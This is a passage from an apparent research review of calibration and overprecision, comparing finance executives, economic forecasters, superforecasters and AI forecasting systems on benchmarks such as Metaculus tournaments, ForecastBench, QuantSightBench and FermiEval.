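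On questions with a percentage as the answer, experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the true values, which made them more likely to contain the truth, but they were also narrower, which made them less likely to. On questions about quantities, the experts did slightly better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues then asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students' prediction for novices was roughly right, at 48%, but they greatly overestimated the experts, expecting their intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

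An expert who is as overprecise as a novice can still be more useful. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, but many people would still prefer the narrow one. Treated as 90% intervals, the narrow range also has the better (lower) interval score, 140,000 compared with 600,000.

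*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), the largest study of specialists' ranges, surveyed senior US finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives gave the return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be below it, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be above it. The low and high figures together make an 80% interval. Asking for them separately tends to reduce overprecision, but only 36.3% of the actual returns fell inside the intervals. In the calmest quarters, 59% did.

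The study collected 13,346 one-year forecasts, but they provide far fewer independent tests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return and the period covers only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. The widths of the intervals are stronger evidence. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past one-year returns was 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than this historical range. They could have copied the historical range without any foresight, and one-year returns are so hard to predict that few people could justify a range a third as wide.

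Ben-David and colleagues found that the executives who were overprecise about the market were also overprecise about their own firms' projects. This makes it less of a concern that they specialize in company finance rather than market forecasting. The low response rate, usually 5% to 8%, is a more serious limitation, since the executives who ignored the survey may have been more or less cautious than those who answered.

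McKenzie and colleagues also review earlier studies of professionals, and most of the results are similar:

| Group and subject | Stated chance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in McKenzie and colleagues' test | 90% | 43–44% |
| Finance executives, S&P 500 one year ahead | 80% | 36% |
| Currency experts and informed novices, one day and one week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| Advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals | 90% or 95% | typically 40–60% |
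| Auditors, account balances | 98% | 93% |

The auditors were much better calibrated than the others, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. However, the researchers had trained them to give probability distributions and let them revise their answers, so auditing experience may not explain their better calibration.

### Economic forecasters

Professional economic forecasters have been overconfident, even though they forecast the same few quantities repeatedly and soon see the results, which should help them do better than most specialists. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, they divide their probability among bins, much as in Haran's method. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports an analysis of 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968, which found that the forecasters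 were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

The evidence on calibration is more mixed when researchers separate near from distant forecasts. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, took the probabilities each forecaster assigned to ranges of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 and turned them into full distributions. They divided the squared error of each forecast by the variance of its distribution. The variance is the squared error a forecaster should expect, so the ratio averages one if the stated uncertainty is right.

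For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, according to Del Negro's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Because the ratio compares squared quantities, the distributions were too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 to 2. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% intervals that narrow would contain the truth between 59% and 76% of the time. This is poor calibration, but better than that of most groups in the table. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so the forecasters were slightly underconfident.

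The long-range result is clear only for output growth more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error includes 1 at every horizon. Underconfidence at short range is also hard to reconcile with the very large gap in the other analysis. The method probably matters, since Del Negro notes that different ways of turning the bins into a distribution give quite different answers, especially at long horizons.

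### The hard-easy effect

The economic forecasters increased their stated uncertainty too little as they forecast further ahead. This resembles the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

Some of this effect is a statistical artefact. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of being right on each question in a hard quiz and a 90% chance in an easy one, but only partly notices the difference and reports average confidence of 65% and 75%. Averaged across the two quizzes, confidence and the share correct are both 70%, so the person has no overall bias. But the hard quiz shows 15 points of overconfidence and the easy one 15 points of underconfidence. This happens because confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right, so it varies less than that chance does. A researcher who chooses mostly hard questions will therefore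 find overconfidence.

Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation, and they found the same pattern in language models. In LifeEval, they measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of zero means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of about one means that it does not adjust at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models, and for Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996. Even if the effect is an artefact, it can do harm, because someone relying on Haiku's confidence would have had almost no warning that a question was hard.

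Moore and Healy show that even a sensible person would misjudge their own performance in this way. A student might expect to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz but come out feeling that she got 1. That feeling is unreliable, so her best estimate lies between the two, perhaps at 2. She will therefore tend to overestimate her score after a hard quiz and underestimate it after an easy one.

In one study, 82 people each took 18 ten-question quizzes. On the hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 on average but thought they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. On the medium ones, their estimates were almost exactly right.

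This explains errors about one's own performance but not overprecision. A student with only a vague feeling about her score ought to allow for a wide range of scores, and nothing in the argument implies that she would make the range too narrow. Moore and Healy say that their theory explains little about when overprecision occurs. In the studies they review, the format of the question increases or reduces overprecision but does not turn it into underprecision. The hard-easy effect is therefore a good reason to distrust claims of overconfidence based on a set of hard yes-or-no questions, but it does much less to explain why the finance executives' ranges were a third of the historical width.

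### Where people are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that US forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. The forecasters' temperature ranges were also fairly well calibrated, although these were 50% and 75% ranges, not the 90% ranges on which people usually do badly.

Forecasters of political events can also be well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift, Minster and colleagues (2017) analysed a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and training reduced the gap further. This doesn't contradict the evidence on specialists' ranges, because these forecasters gave probabilities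 for events rather than ranges and were not chosen as subject specialists.

For specialists, the main attempt to get calibrated ranges is a method of expert elicitation that Roger Cooke, whose coin-tossing example appeared earlier, developed. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest, and also for a set of test questions, often around ten, to which the analysts know the answers and the experts don't. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above. Cooke's method measures the departure from those shares:

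departure = 2N Σ s × ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four regions, and p is the expected share. The expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that, by chance, a perfectly calibrated expert's s would differ from p by at least this much.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's four regions contain 1, 5, 4 and 0 true values, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. The second's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten 90% intervals missed the true value, and the score is 0.0018. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how concentrated the expert's distributions are, and uses the product as the expert's weight when it averages the panel's distributions. Concentration usually varies much less between experts than calibration does, so the second, overprecise expert would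 have almost no influence. Below a chosen cut-off, the weight is zero.

Weighting experts by their answers to test questions has mostly worked better than weighting them equally when checked on held-back test questions, though not for every panel. Ten questions are too few to distinguish a good expert from a very good one, but they are enough to identify someone whose 90% intervals usually miss the true value. The quality of the weights also depends on how closely the test questions resemble the real ones. An engineer who is well calibrated about past pipe failures may be poorly calibrated about a design that nobody has built.

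### Feedback and incentives

Weather forecasters see the result of each forecast within a day or so, then make another of the same kind. The speed and repetition seem to matter more for calibration than just getting feedback. Economic forecasters also get regular feedback, but they wait months for each result, and one recession can make many of their forecasts wrong at once.

The finance executives did learn something from their mistakes. A follow-up to the survey, by Graham, Harvey, Payne and others, tracked executives who took part more than once. When the actual return fell outside an executive's range, the executive gave a wider range the next time, but it was still much too narrow. In Moore and Healy's experiment, people saw their scores after every quiz, but their errors in estimating their own performance did not steadily decline. Each quiz differed in topic or difficulty, so the previous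 score was a poor guide to the next.

A commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasonably objects that most studies of intervals give people no reason to report their true beliefs. Someone who wants to sound knowledgeable may prefer a narrow range, and a survey respondent usually loses nothing by giving one. The interval score already provides a suitable reward for intervals with a fixed stated chance of containing the true value, although the commenter suggests that designing such a reward may be difficult in theory.

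Paying people for honest estimates doesn't remove every error. Moore and Healy paid participants for their quiz-score predictions under a proper scoring rule and told them that honest reports would earn the most, but the hard-easy effect still appeared. Participants gave probabilities for quiz scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much such payments would widen specialists' ranges.

### Specialists and superforecasters on the same questions

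The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison of the accuracy of superforecasters and subject experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from the two groups to forecast risks from artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

On questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups had nearly identical accuracy scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in accuracy.

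Experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate overall, but their forecasts differed greatly on some questions. For four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. These surprises do not show how well calibrated either group was, because there are few of them and the four AI results share a cause.

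Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

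### Choosing the human side of a comparison

A model should be compared with the people it would replace. For estimates of a bridge's cost or a country's population, those people are specialists such as engineers and demographers. A separate result for skilled forecasters would show whether forecasting practice adds anything. Students answering trivia questions are too weak a standard. A single specialist is also too weak when the decision would normally go to a panel, so the test should include the panel's combined forecast, preferably calculated with both Cooke's weights and equal weights. It should also include a simple trend forecast, because outperforming people means little if the trend forecast is more accurate than both the people and the model.

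People and models should answer the same questions, with the same information, in the same format. Asking for a range in one step would exaggerate human overprecision, while asking only for the probability of a given range could hide it. Asking separately for several quantiles, or for the probabilities of bins that cover every possible value, avoids both problems and lets researchers report both coverage and the interval score.

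In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) plans to compare people and models by having both give a whole distribution of beliefs. Moore will count a distribution as overprecise if its average spread is smaller than that of the true distribution. This works when researchers know the true distribution, as they do from life tables. For a one-off quantity, such as the cost of a particular bridge, they still need to measure coverage over many questions.

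## The case that models match or beat experts

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, claims that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. The leading systems come from start-ups that add search, instructions and other tools to general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alexander estimates that the general models are only about six months behind these systems. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster answers on demand, so AI would change how people get forecasts even if it only matched the superforecasters.

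The evidence comes mainly from two contests between AI systems and skilled forecasters. There is much less evidence about specialists, and almost none on how the ranges they give compare with those given by models.

### Ranges from specialists and models

The most direct test would ask specialists and models for ranges on the same quantities, then report the coverage and width of both sets. No published study seems to do this, and the nearest ones each lack part of the comparison.

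*Had enough of experts?* (2024) asked models questions worded much like those in a published elicitation exercise with specialists. The models answered as an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, and the prompts sometimes mentioned SHELF, a widely used protocol for expert elicitation. The study compared the models' answers with the specialists' distributions only qualitatively, so it did not measure coverage for either. Another experiment in the study did use quantities with known values, the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, but it compared the models' answers with weather records, not with meteorologists' judgements.

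In economics, *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model's answers, averaged over each quarter, track the optimism of finance executives beyond what other surveys capture. From one of those surveys, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the study takes the mean growth forecast for the year ahead. This mean is a single figure, so the comparison covers the level of the forecasts but not their uncertainty.

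Results from separate studies can't show whether models or experts are better calibrated when the questions were different. The finance executives' 80% intervals contained 36% of actual share returns, while the best model in QuantSightBench covered 79% of true values with 90% intervals, but nobody knows how the executives would have done on the model's questions. Similarly, the models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* had low coverage when estimating figures such as the prevalence of diseases, but that doesn't show that epidemiologists would have done better.

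If specialists' intervals contained 50% of the true values and a model's contained 75%, a proper comparison would usually need only about 50 independent questions to show the difference. The harder part is probably getting specialists to answer 50 questions in their own field whose answers will be known soon.

### Ten bots against ten Pros

Metaculus provides the closest to a fair comparison with skilled forecasters. In its Spring 2026 tournament, which ran from January to April, automated forecasters ("bots") answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. Of those 99, 63 were yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. One numeric question was about the average US price of petrol in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. On numeric questions, both sides gave a whole probability distribution, so the results cover ranges as well as single estimates.

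Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots could not copy them. It chose most of the rules to treat the two sides alike. Each side had a team of ten, and Metaculus pooled both teams' forecasts the same way, taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the distributions for numeric ones. It picked the bot team based on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot couldn't make the team by getting lucky on the shared ones. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half, which gave them slightly fresher news.

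The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no event that occurs, it is:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bot team averaged −1.25 over the 99 questions, which is not significantly different from zero. On the yes-or-no questions alone, it averaged −2.51, the score it would get by giving 58.5% to outcomes the Pros gave 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the corresponding score was −14.8, equivalent to giving those outcomes less than 52%.

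| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The Summer 2026 result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on Metaculus and the forum LessWrong on 1 December. The Pros' lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The margin in the table is calculated from that p-value and is wider than the margin for spring, so the summer score is weaker evidence of a tie even though it is closer to zero. Wilson finds no significant change between spring and summer. The large change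 came between mid-2025 and early 2026.

The bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions in the spring, after losing by 23.2 points in the second quarter of 2025. This is the most striking result for the view that models now handle quantities better than skilled forecasters.

The bots' average lead of 3.47 points per question comes from the 21 numeric questions with continuous answers. The overall average implies that they were also slightly ahead on the other six. The lead totals about 73 points, and on a logarithmic scale one badly missed forecast can account for that much. Metaculus gives no margin of error for the numeric score, because the sample was too small and the scores were too far from a bell curve, and it warns against relying much on the breakdown. Across all 99 questions, the Pros won 64% of the time, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The numeric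 result is good evidence that the bots are no longer far behind, but not that they are ahead.

Two details of the rules also affect numeric scores. Bots submit distributions through software, so some put all their probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be one, such as a count of aircraft deliveries. This raised their scores even though they predicted the outcomes no better, and people drawing a curve on a screen couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removes the advantage. The platform also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's permitted range, so bots aren't penalized for their very worst answers, although the on-screen interface prevents people from submitting such answers too.

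### Pooled teams and single forecasters

A team of ten bots might match a team of ten people even if the typical bot is worse than the typical person, as it still was in spring. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Wilson reports that by summer only four of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Individual rankings are noisier than team scores because luck can move any one bot up or down, but the change suggests that single bots have also gained on people.

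Bots also differ from the language models they use. Metaculus built bots from one general model each, with a standard prompt and a news search, and the best of these finished 18th of 173 in the spring tournament. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, then adjust the result to improve its calibration and keep it within set limits. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability gets none of these steps unless the company behind it has built them in.

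Models have also done well in public competitions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has since begun working with Preseen, one of the start-ups. An informed sceptic's change of mind is some evidence of the models' ability, but the competition was still under way, and with hundreds of entrants the top places partly reflect luck.

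### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The other main contest is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not rule out equal accuracy, but they do not establish it either, and the Institute claims likely parity rather than a win.

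Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from statistical series such as economic indicators and share prices. The others are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table that uses only dataset questions. The Institute suggests that models have an advantage on these questions because they mostly require looking up data and working out how often something has happened before. It therefore treats market questions as the better test of human-like judgement. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

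The order of importance might be reversed for numeric judgement. An analyst who needs next year's inflation rate also has to look up data and extend a series sensibly, so the ability to read statistics without tiring is a real advantage. But the forecasters gave probabilities for events, even when the event concerned a quantity, so the results are not direct evidence about ranges.

#### A human baseline from 2024

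Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is the sharpest reply to the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while AI developers have kept improving their systems since. The Institute acknowledges that its statistical link between the old human forecasts and newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

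The link is easiest to see for market questions, where *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructed it from the public code. ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so each result is a margin over or under the market. The 39 superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 settled market questions, against 0.1003 for the market price, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different and later set of questions. The margin of error on each lead is nearly as large as the lead itself, so the difference of 0.0047 between them means little.

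Such a comparison works only if beating the market was about equally hard in both periods. It would fail if, for example, the superforecasters had been given more questions with uncertain prices, which leave more room for improvement. Dominus checked this and found that correcting for the mix of questions would change the superforecasters' margin by only 0.0006. This doesn't show whether prediction markets have become harder to beat since 2024. The method understates the newer systems' skill if they have, and overstates it if prices have become less accurate.

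Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is harder to dismiss, because randomised trials have found that teams who discuss their forecasts do better than individuals. Taking the median of 39 superforecasters' answers combines their forecasts, but they still didn't discuss them. Metaculus's tournaments avoid both problems, since the Pros could talk to each other and answered new questions every season. Good Judgment cites those tournaments to support its case, saying that the Pros led "by a large margin". That describes most seasons up to mid-2025, but not Spring 2026.

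#### Copying the market price

On market questions, forecasters see the price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system could simply repeat it. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and asks how much forecasting the top systems do.

Dominus's analysis shows how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price, and scores them on an index where always forecasting 50% gets 50 points. The typical run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so these models lost accuracy by adjusting it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than repeating the price would have.

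Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, both did better than copying the prices would have, so copying can't fully explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the comparison is not one-sided. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

It is less clear whether any entry beats the market. ForecastBench compares entries with the market price on the day the forecast is due, which is more accurate than the older price the forecasters saw. Against that price, 442 of the 527 entries Dominus tested did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests. He argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out before his analysis. This argument is unconvincing for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for scoring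 well on much the same questions.

In a Financial Times test summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards as well as the market did. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters beat the market on such decisions, partly by keeping their forecast of a cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That single forecast is little evidence of good calibration.

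Copying a market price is a sensible way to get the best forecast, but many quantities have no market. A model that starts from a price and adjusts it slightly has shown little about how it would estimate the final cost of a bridge. Dataset questions are more informative about that, because most statistical series have no prediction-market price to copy. AI systems have done best on these questions.

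If the systems beat markets, their owners should be able to make money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports, and believes, one founder's claim to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But successful traders are more likely than unsuccessful ones to talk about their results, and a trader can profit by finding some wrong prices without being well calibrated across all questions.

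### Political scientists and AI forecasters

Unlike either of these contests, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) involves specialists in the proper sense. In July 2026 this group, which monitors the state of American democracy, asked 568 political scientists to estimate the probability of six events, such as the president announcing a suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court). It compared their forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

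The forecasts were fairly close on four of the six events. The largest differences were on the other two:

| Event | Political scientists, adjusted | Metaculus community | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more losing candidates in competitive races refuse to concede after the 2026 elections | 14% | 17% | 26–42% |
| An executive official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order, 2027–2028 | 11–24% (with AI systems) | 45% | 11–24% (with experts) |

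The specialists were closer to the human forecasters on one event and to the AI systems on the other, so the forecasts did not divide simply between people and machines. Bright Line Watch compared the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the comparison does not show which group was more accurate. Four of the six events concern 2027 and 2028.

The survey is more informative about the specialists' calibration. Political scientists had overestimated the chance of damaging events in earlier surveys, so Bright Line Watch used their past forecasts and the outcomes to adjust the new ones. It did not adjust the AI systems' forecasts, so any bias in them remains. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus community's to 11 August, so the community had almost two more months of news.

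On a longer list of questions that Bright Line Watch did not put to the specialists, the AI systems showed a clear strength in finding relevant facts. Preseen and FutureSearch found that a recently retired vice admiral was already running for Congress, so they gave a probability of 99% or 100% that a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance at 7%. In other cases the systems read too much into existing evidence. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state law against lawsuits that aim to silence critics would be repealed, while the Metaculus community gave 3%. Bright Line Watch did not think Preseen's evidence settled the question.

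The AI systems also disagreed with each other. Across 38 events in 2027 and 2028, FutureSearch's average probability was 42%, Mantic's 34% and Preseen's 31%. These averages imply that about 16, 13 and 12 of the events will happen, so the three systems can't all be perfectly calibrated. The outcomes may not show which system is best calibrated, because many of the events depend on the conduct of a single administration and so are not independent.

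### Why a better score is not better calibration

A calibration curve plots how often events happened against the probabilities forecasters gave them. Neither Metaculus's report on the spring tournament nor the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement includes one. Bright Line Watch estimated the relationship between probability and frequency for the political scientists' earlier forecasts, but not for the AI systems. The claims of parity are therefore based on scores that combine calibration with accuracy.

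A team could win on Metaculus's numeric questions and still be overprecise. Suppose the Pros' errors in forecasting petrol prices have a standard deviation of 10 cents, and their forecast distributions have the same standard deviation, as they should. The bots' errors have a standard deviation of only 7 cents, but their forecast distributions have a standard deviation of 5 cents. If the errors and forecast distributions are all normal, the bots' 90% intervals contain the true price only 76% of the time. The bots still have the better expected logarithmic score, by 0.21 per question, because the benefit of their smaller errors outweighs the penalty for overprecision.

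The same reasoning limits how overprecise the bot team can have been, because logarithmic scores heavily penalize extreme certainty. Suppose the bots' distributions had been only 40% as wide as their errors required, as was true of some people in Soll and Klayman's experiments. To match the score of well-calibrated Pros, the bots would have needed errors about five and a half times smaller. It is hard to believe that they were that much more accurate, so the numeric result is evidence against severe overprecision in the pooled forecasts, though it rests on only 21 questions.

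This is weaker evidence about a single model, because pooling can make a team better calibrated than its members. Metaculus would need to publish coverage for the team, each bot and the Pros on the same questions before anyone could separate the effect of pooling from the calibration of individual bots. ForecastBench may provide similar data, since the Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecasts.

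## The case that models' ranges are too narrow

The contests with skilled forecasters reported overall scores, which don't show how often models' ranges contained the truth (their coverage). Benchmarks that measure coverage find that it usually falls short of the stated confidence level. The best model in one test missed that level by 11 percentage points, and the worst model in another missed it by 86. The gap depends heavily on what researchers ask and how they ask it. Almost none of these tests included people, so low coverage alone doesn't show that experts would have done better.

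### Forecasting quantities in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko drew the 1,000 questions in QuantSightBench from news articles on subjects ranging from finance to sport. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested only models whose documented training data ended before September 2025, and asked for 90% intervals in three settings. The models had either the question alone, the question with some background, or a search tool covering about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025.

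With the search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage (79.1%) and DeepSeek v3.2 had the worst (61.5%). Background information generally raised coverage, and search raised it further. Open models such as DeepSeek v3.2 gained most from search. The strongest models gained little, so a lack of recent news probably doesn't explain why their ranges are too narrow.

Leakage would raise coverage, so it can't explain the shortfall either. One sample question asks how much climate finance rich countries have promised poorer ones each year by 2035. Governments had already agreed on the answer, $300 billion, at the COP29 summit in November 2024, so a model could recall it. If many questions were like this, the shortfall on quantities that were still unknown would be larger than 11 points.

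Coverage fell as the true values got larger. For values between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80%. Above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several covered less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have a poor sense of scale, but part of the decline may come from grouping the questions by their true values. Suppose a forecaster gives a range of 50,000 to 90,000 for a hundred similar quantities, and five of them turn out higher. Any that exceed 100,000 will fall in the top group, and all of them will be misses, even though the forecaster was well calibrated overall. Grouping the questions by the size of the forecast would avoid this problem.

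The models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, which suggests that the ranges partly reflect how hard a question is. However, dividing both the width and the error by the true value, as the analysis does, can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a model always estimated 100, with a range of 80 to 120. If the true value was 100, its relative width would be 0.4 and its relative error 0. If the true value was 10, they would be 4 and 9.

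The models also widened their ranges too little, if at all. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on harder questions. When Qin and Andriushchenko varied the stated confidence for three of the models, coverage was again too low at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the shortfall grew as the stated confidence rose.

### Estimating orders of magnitude

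In FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues used questions from the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. For each of 500 questions, three small commercial models gave a low and a high power of ten as the ends of a 99% interval. These intervals contained the listed answer only about 65% of the time.

Coverage also barely changed with the stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals covered 63% of answers, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%. Epstein and colleagues explain this with a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model's learned knowledge supports a full distribution of possible answers, but that each reply uses only a random slice of it as if it were the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, a stated 90% interval covers 0.90 × β. With β at 0.65, the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals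 would cover 58.5%, 62% and 64%, close to the flat pattern in the data.

The theory implies that users could correct for narrow ranges by asking the same question many times and combining the replies. For a 90% interval, the user would take the 5th percentile of all the low ends and the 95th percentile of all the high ends. With β at 0.65, the low ends would be spread evenly between about the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution, and their 5th percentile would be exactly the 5th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this result holds for any β, but they report no experiment that tests the method. The method also depends on the full distribution being right. If a model has misunderstood the question, every slice will be in the wrong place.

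Some of the misses may be errors in the answer key. The key gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but the correct number is roughly 4 × 10¹⁴, since the state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.85 square centimetres. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right, but the test would count it as a miss. Such errors would have to be very common to explain a miss rate of 35%, but if only 2% of the key's answers were wrong, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would struggle to reach a hit rate of 99%.

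### Estimating population statistics

The lowest coverage comes from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, which asked models to estimate 400 figures, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Within a model family, the larger model did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

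In the nine models that could reason at greater length before answering, more reasoning widened the intervals relative to the estimates but did not significantly improve coverage across the group. In Qin and Andriushchenko's own test, going from low to high effort raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Search also had different effects in the two tests. In a small trial on the population statistics, it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error.

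Many of these intervals were in the wrong place as well as too narrow. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median of the true values was 40.3%.

The wording may partly explain the narrow ranges. The sample prompt uses the term "95% confidence interval", which in statistics usually describes sampling error, meaning how much a survey's result would vary across random samples. For a large national survey, that might be a percentage point or two either way. A model that reported this margin would have very low coverage, but the margin would not show how reliable the model's own estimate was. Some questions were also vague. One was about the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", a phrase with no fixed meaning, so a range that reflected the uncertainty would have to be very wide.

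A test that used two of the same data sources but a more carefully worded request had less extreme results. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for a whole distribution expressing their uncertainty about the true value of each of 178 statistics. Most of these statistics, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, describe randomly chosen subgroups, so few are likely to have been published. The models' distributions were too narrow for start-up finance and health but too wide for the labour market. The two tests used different models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to wording alone.

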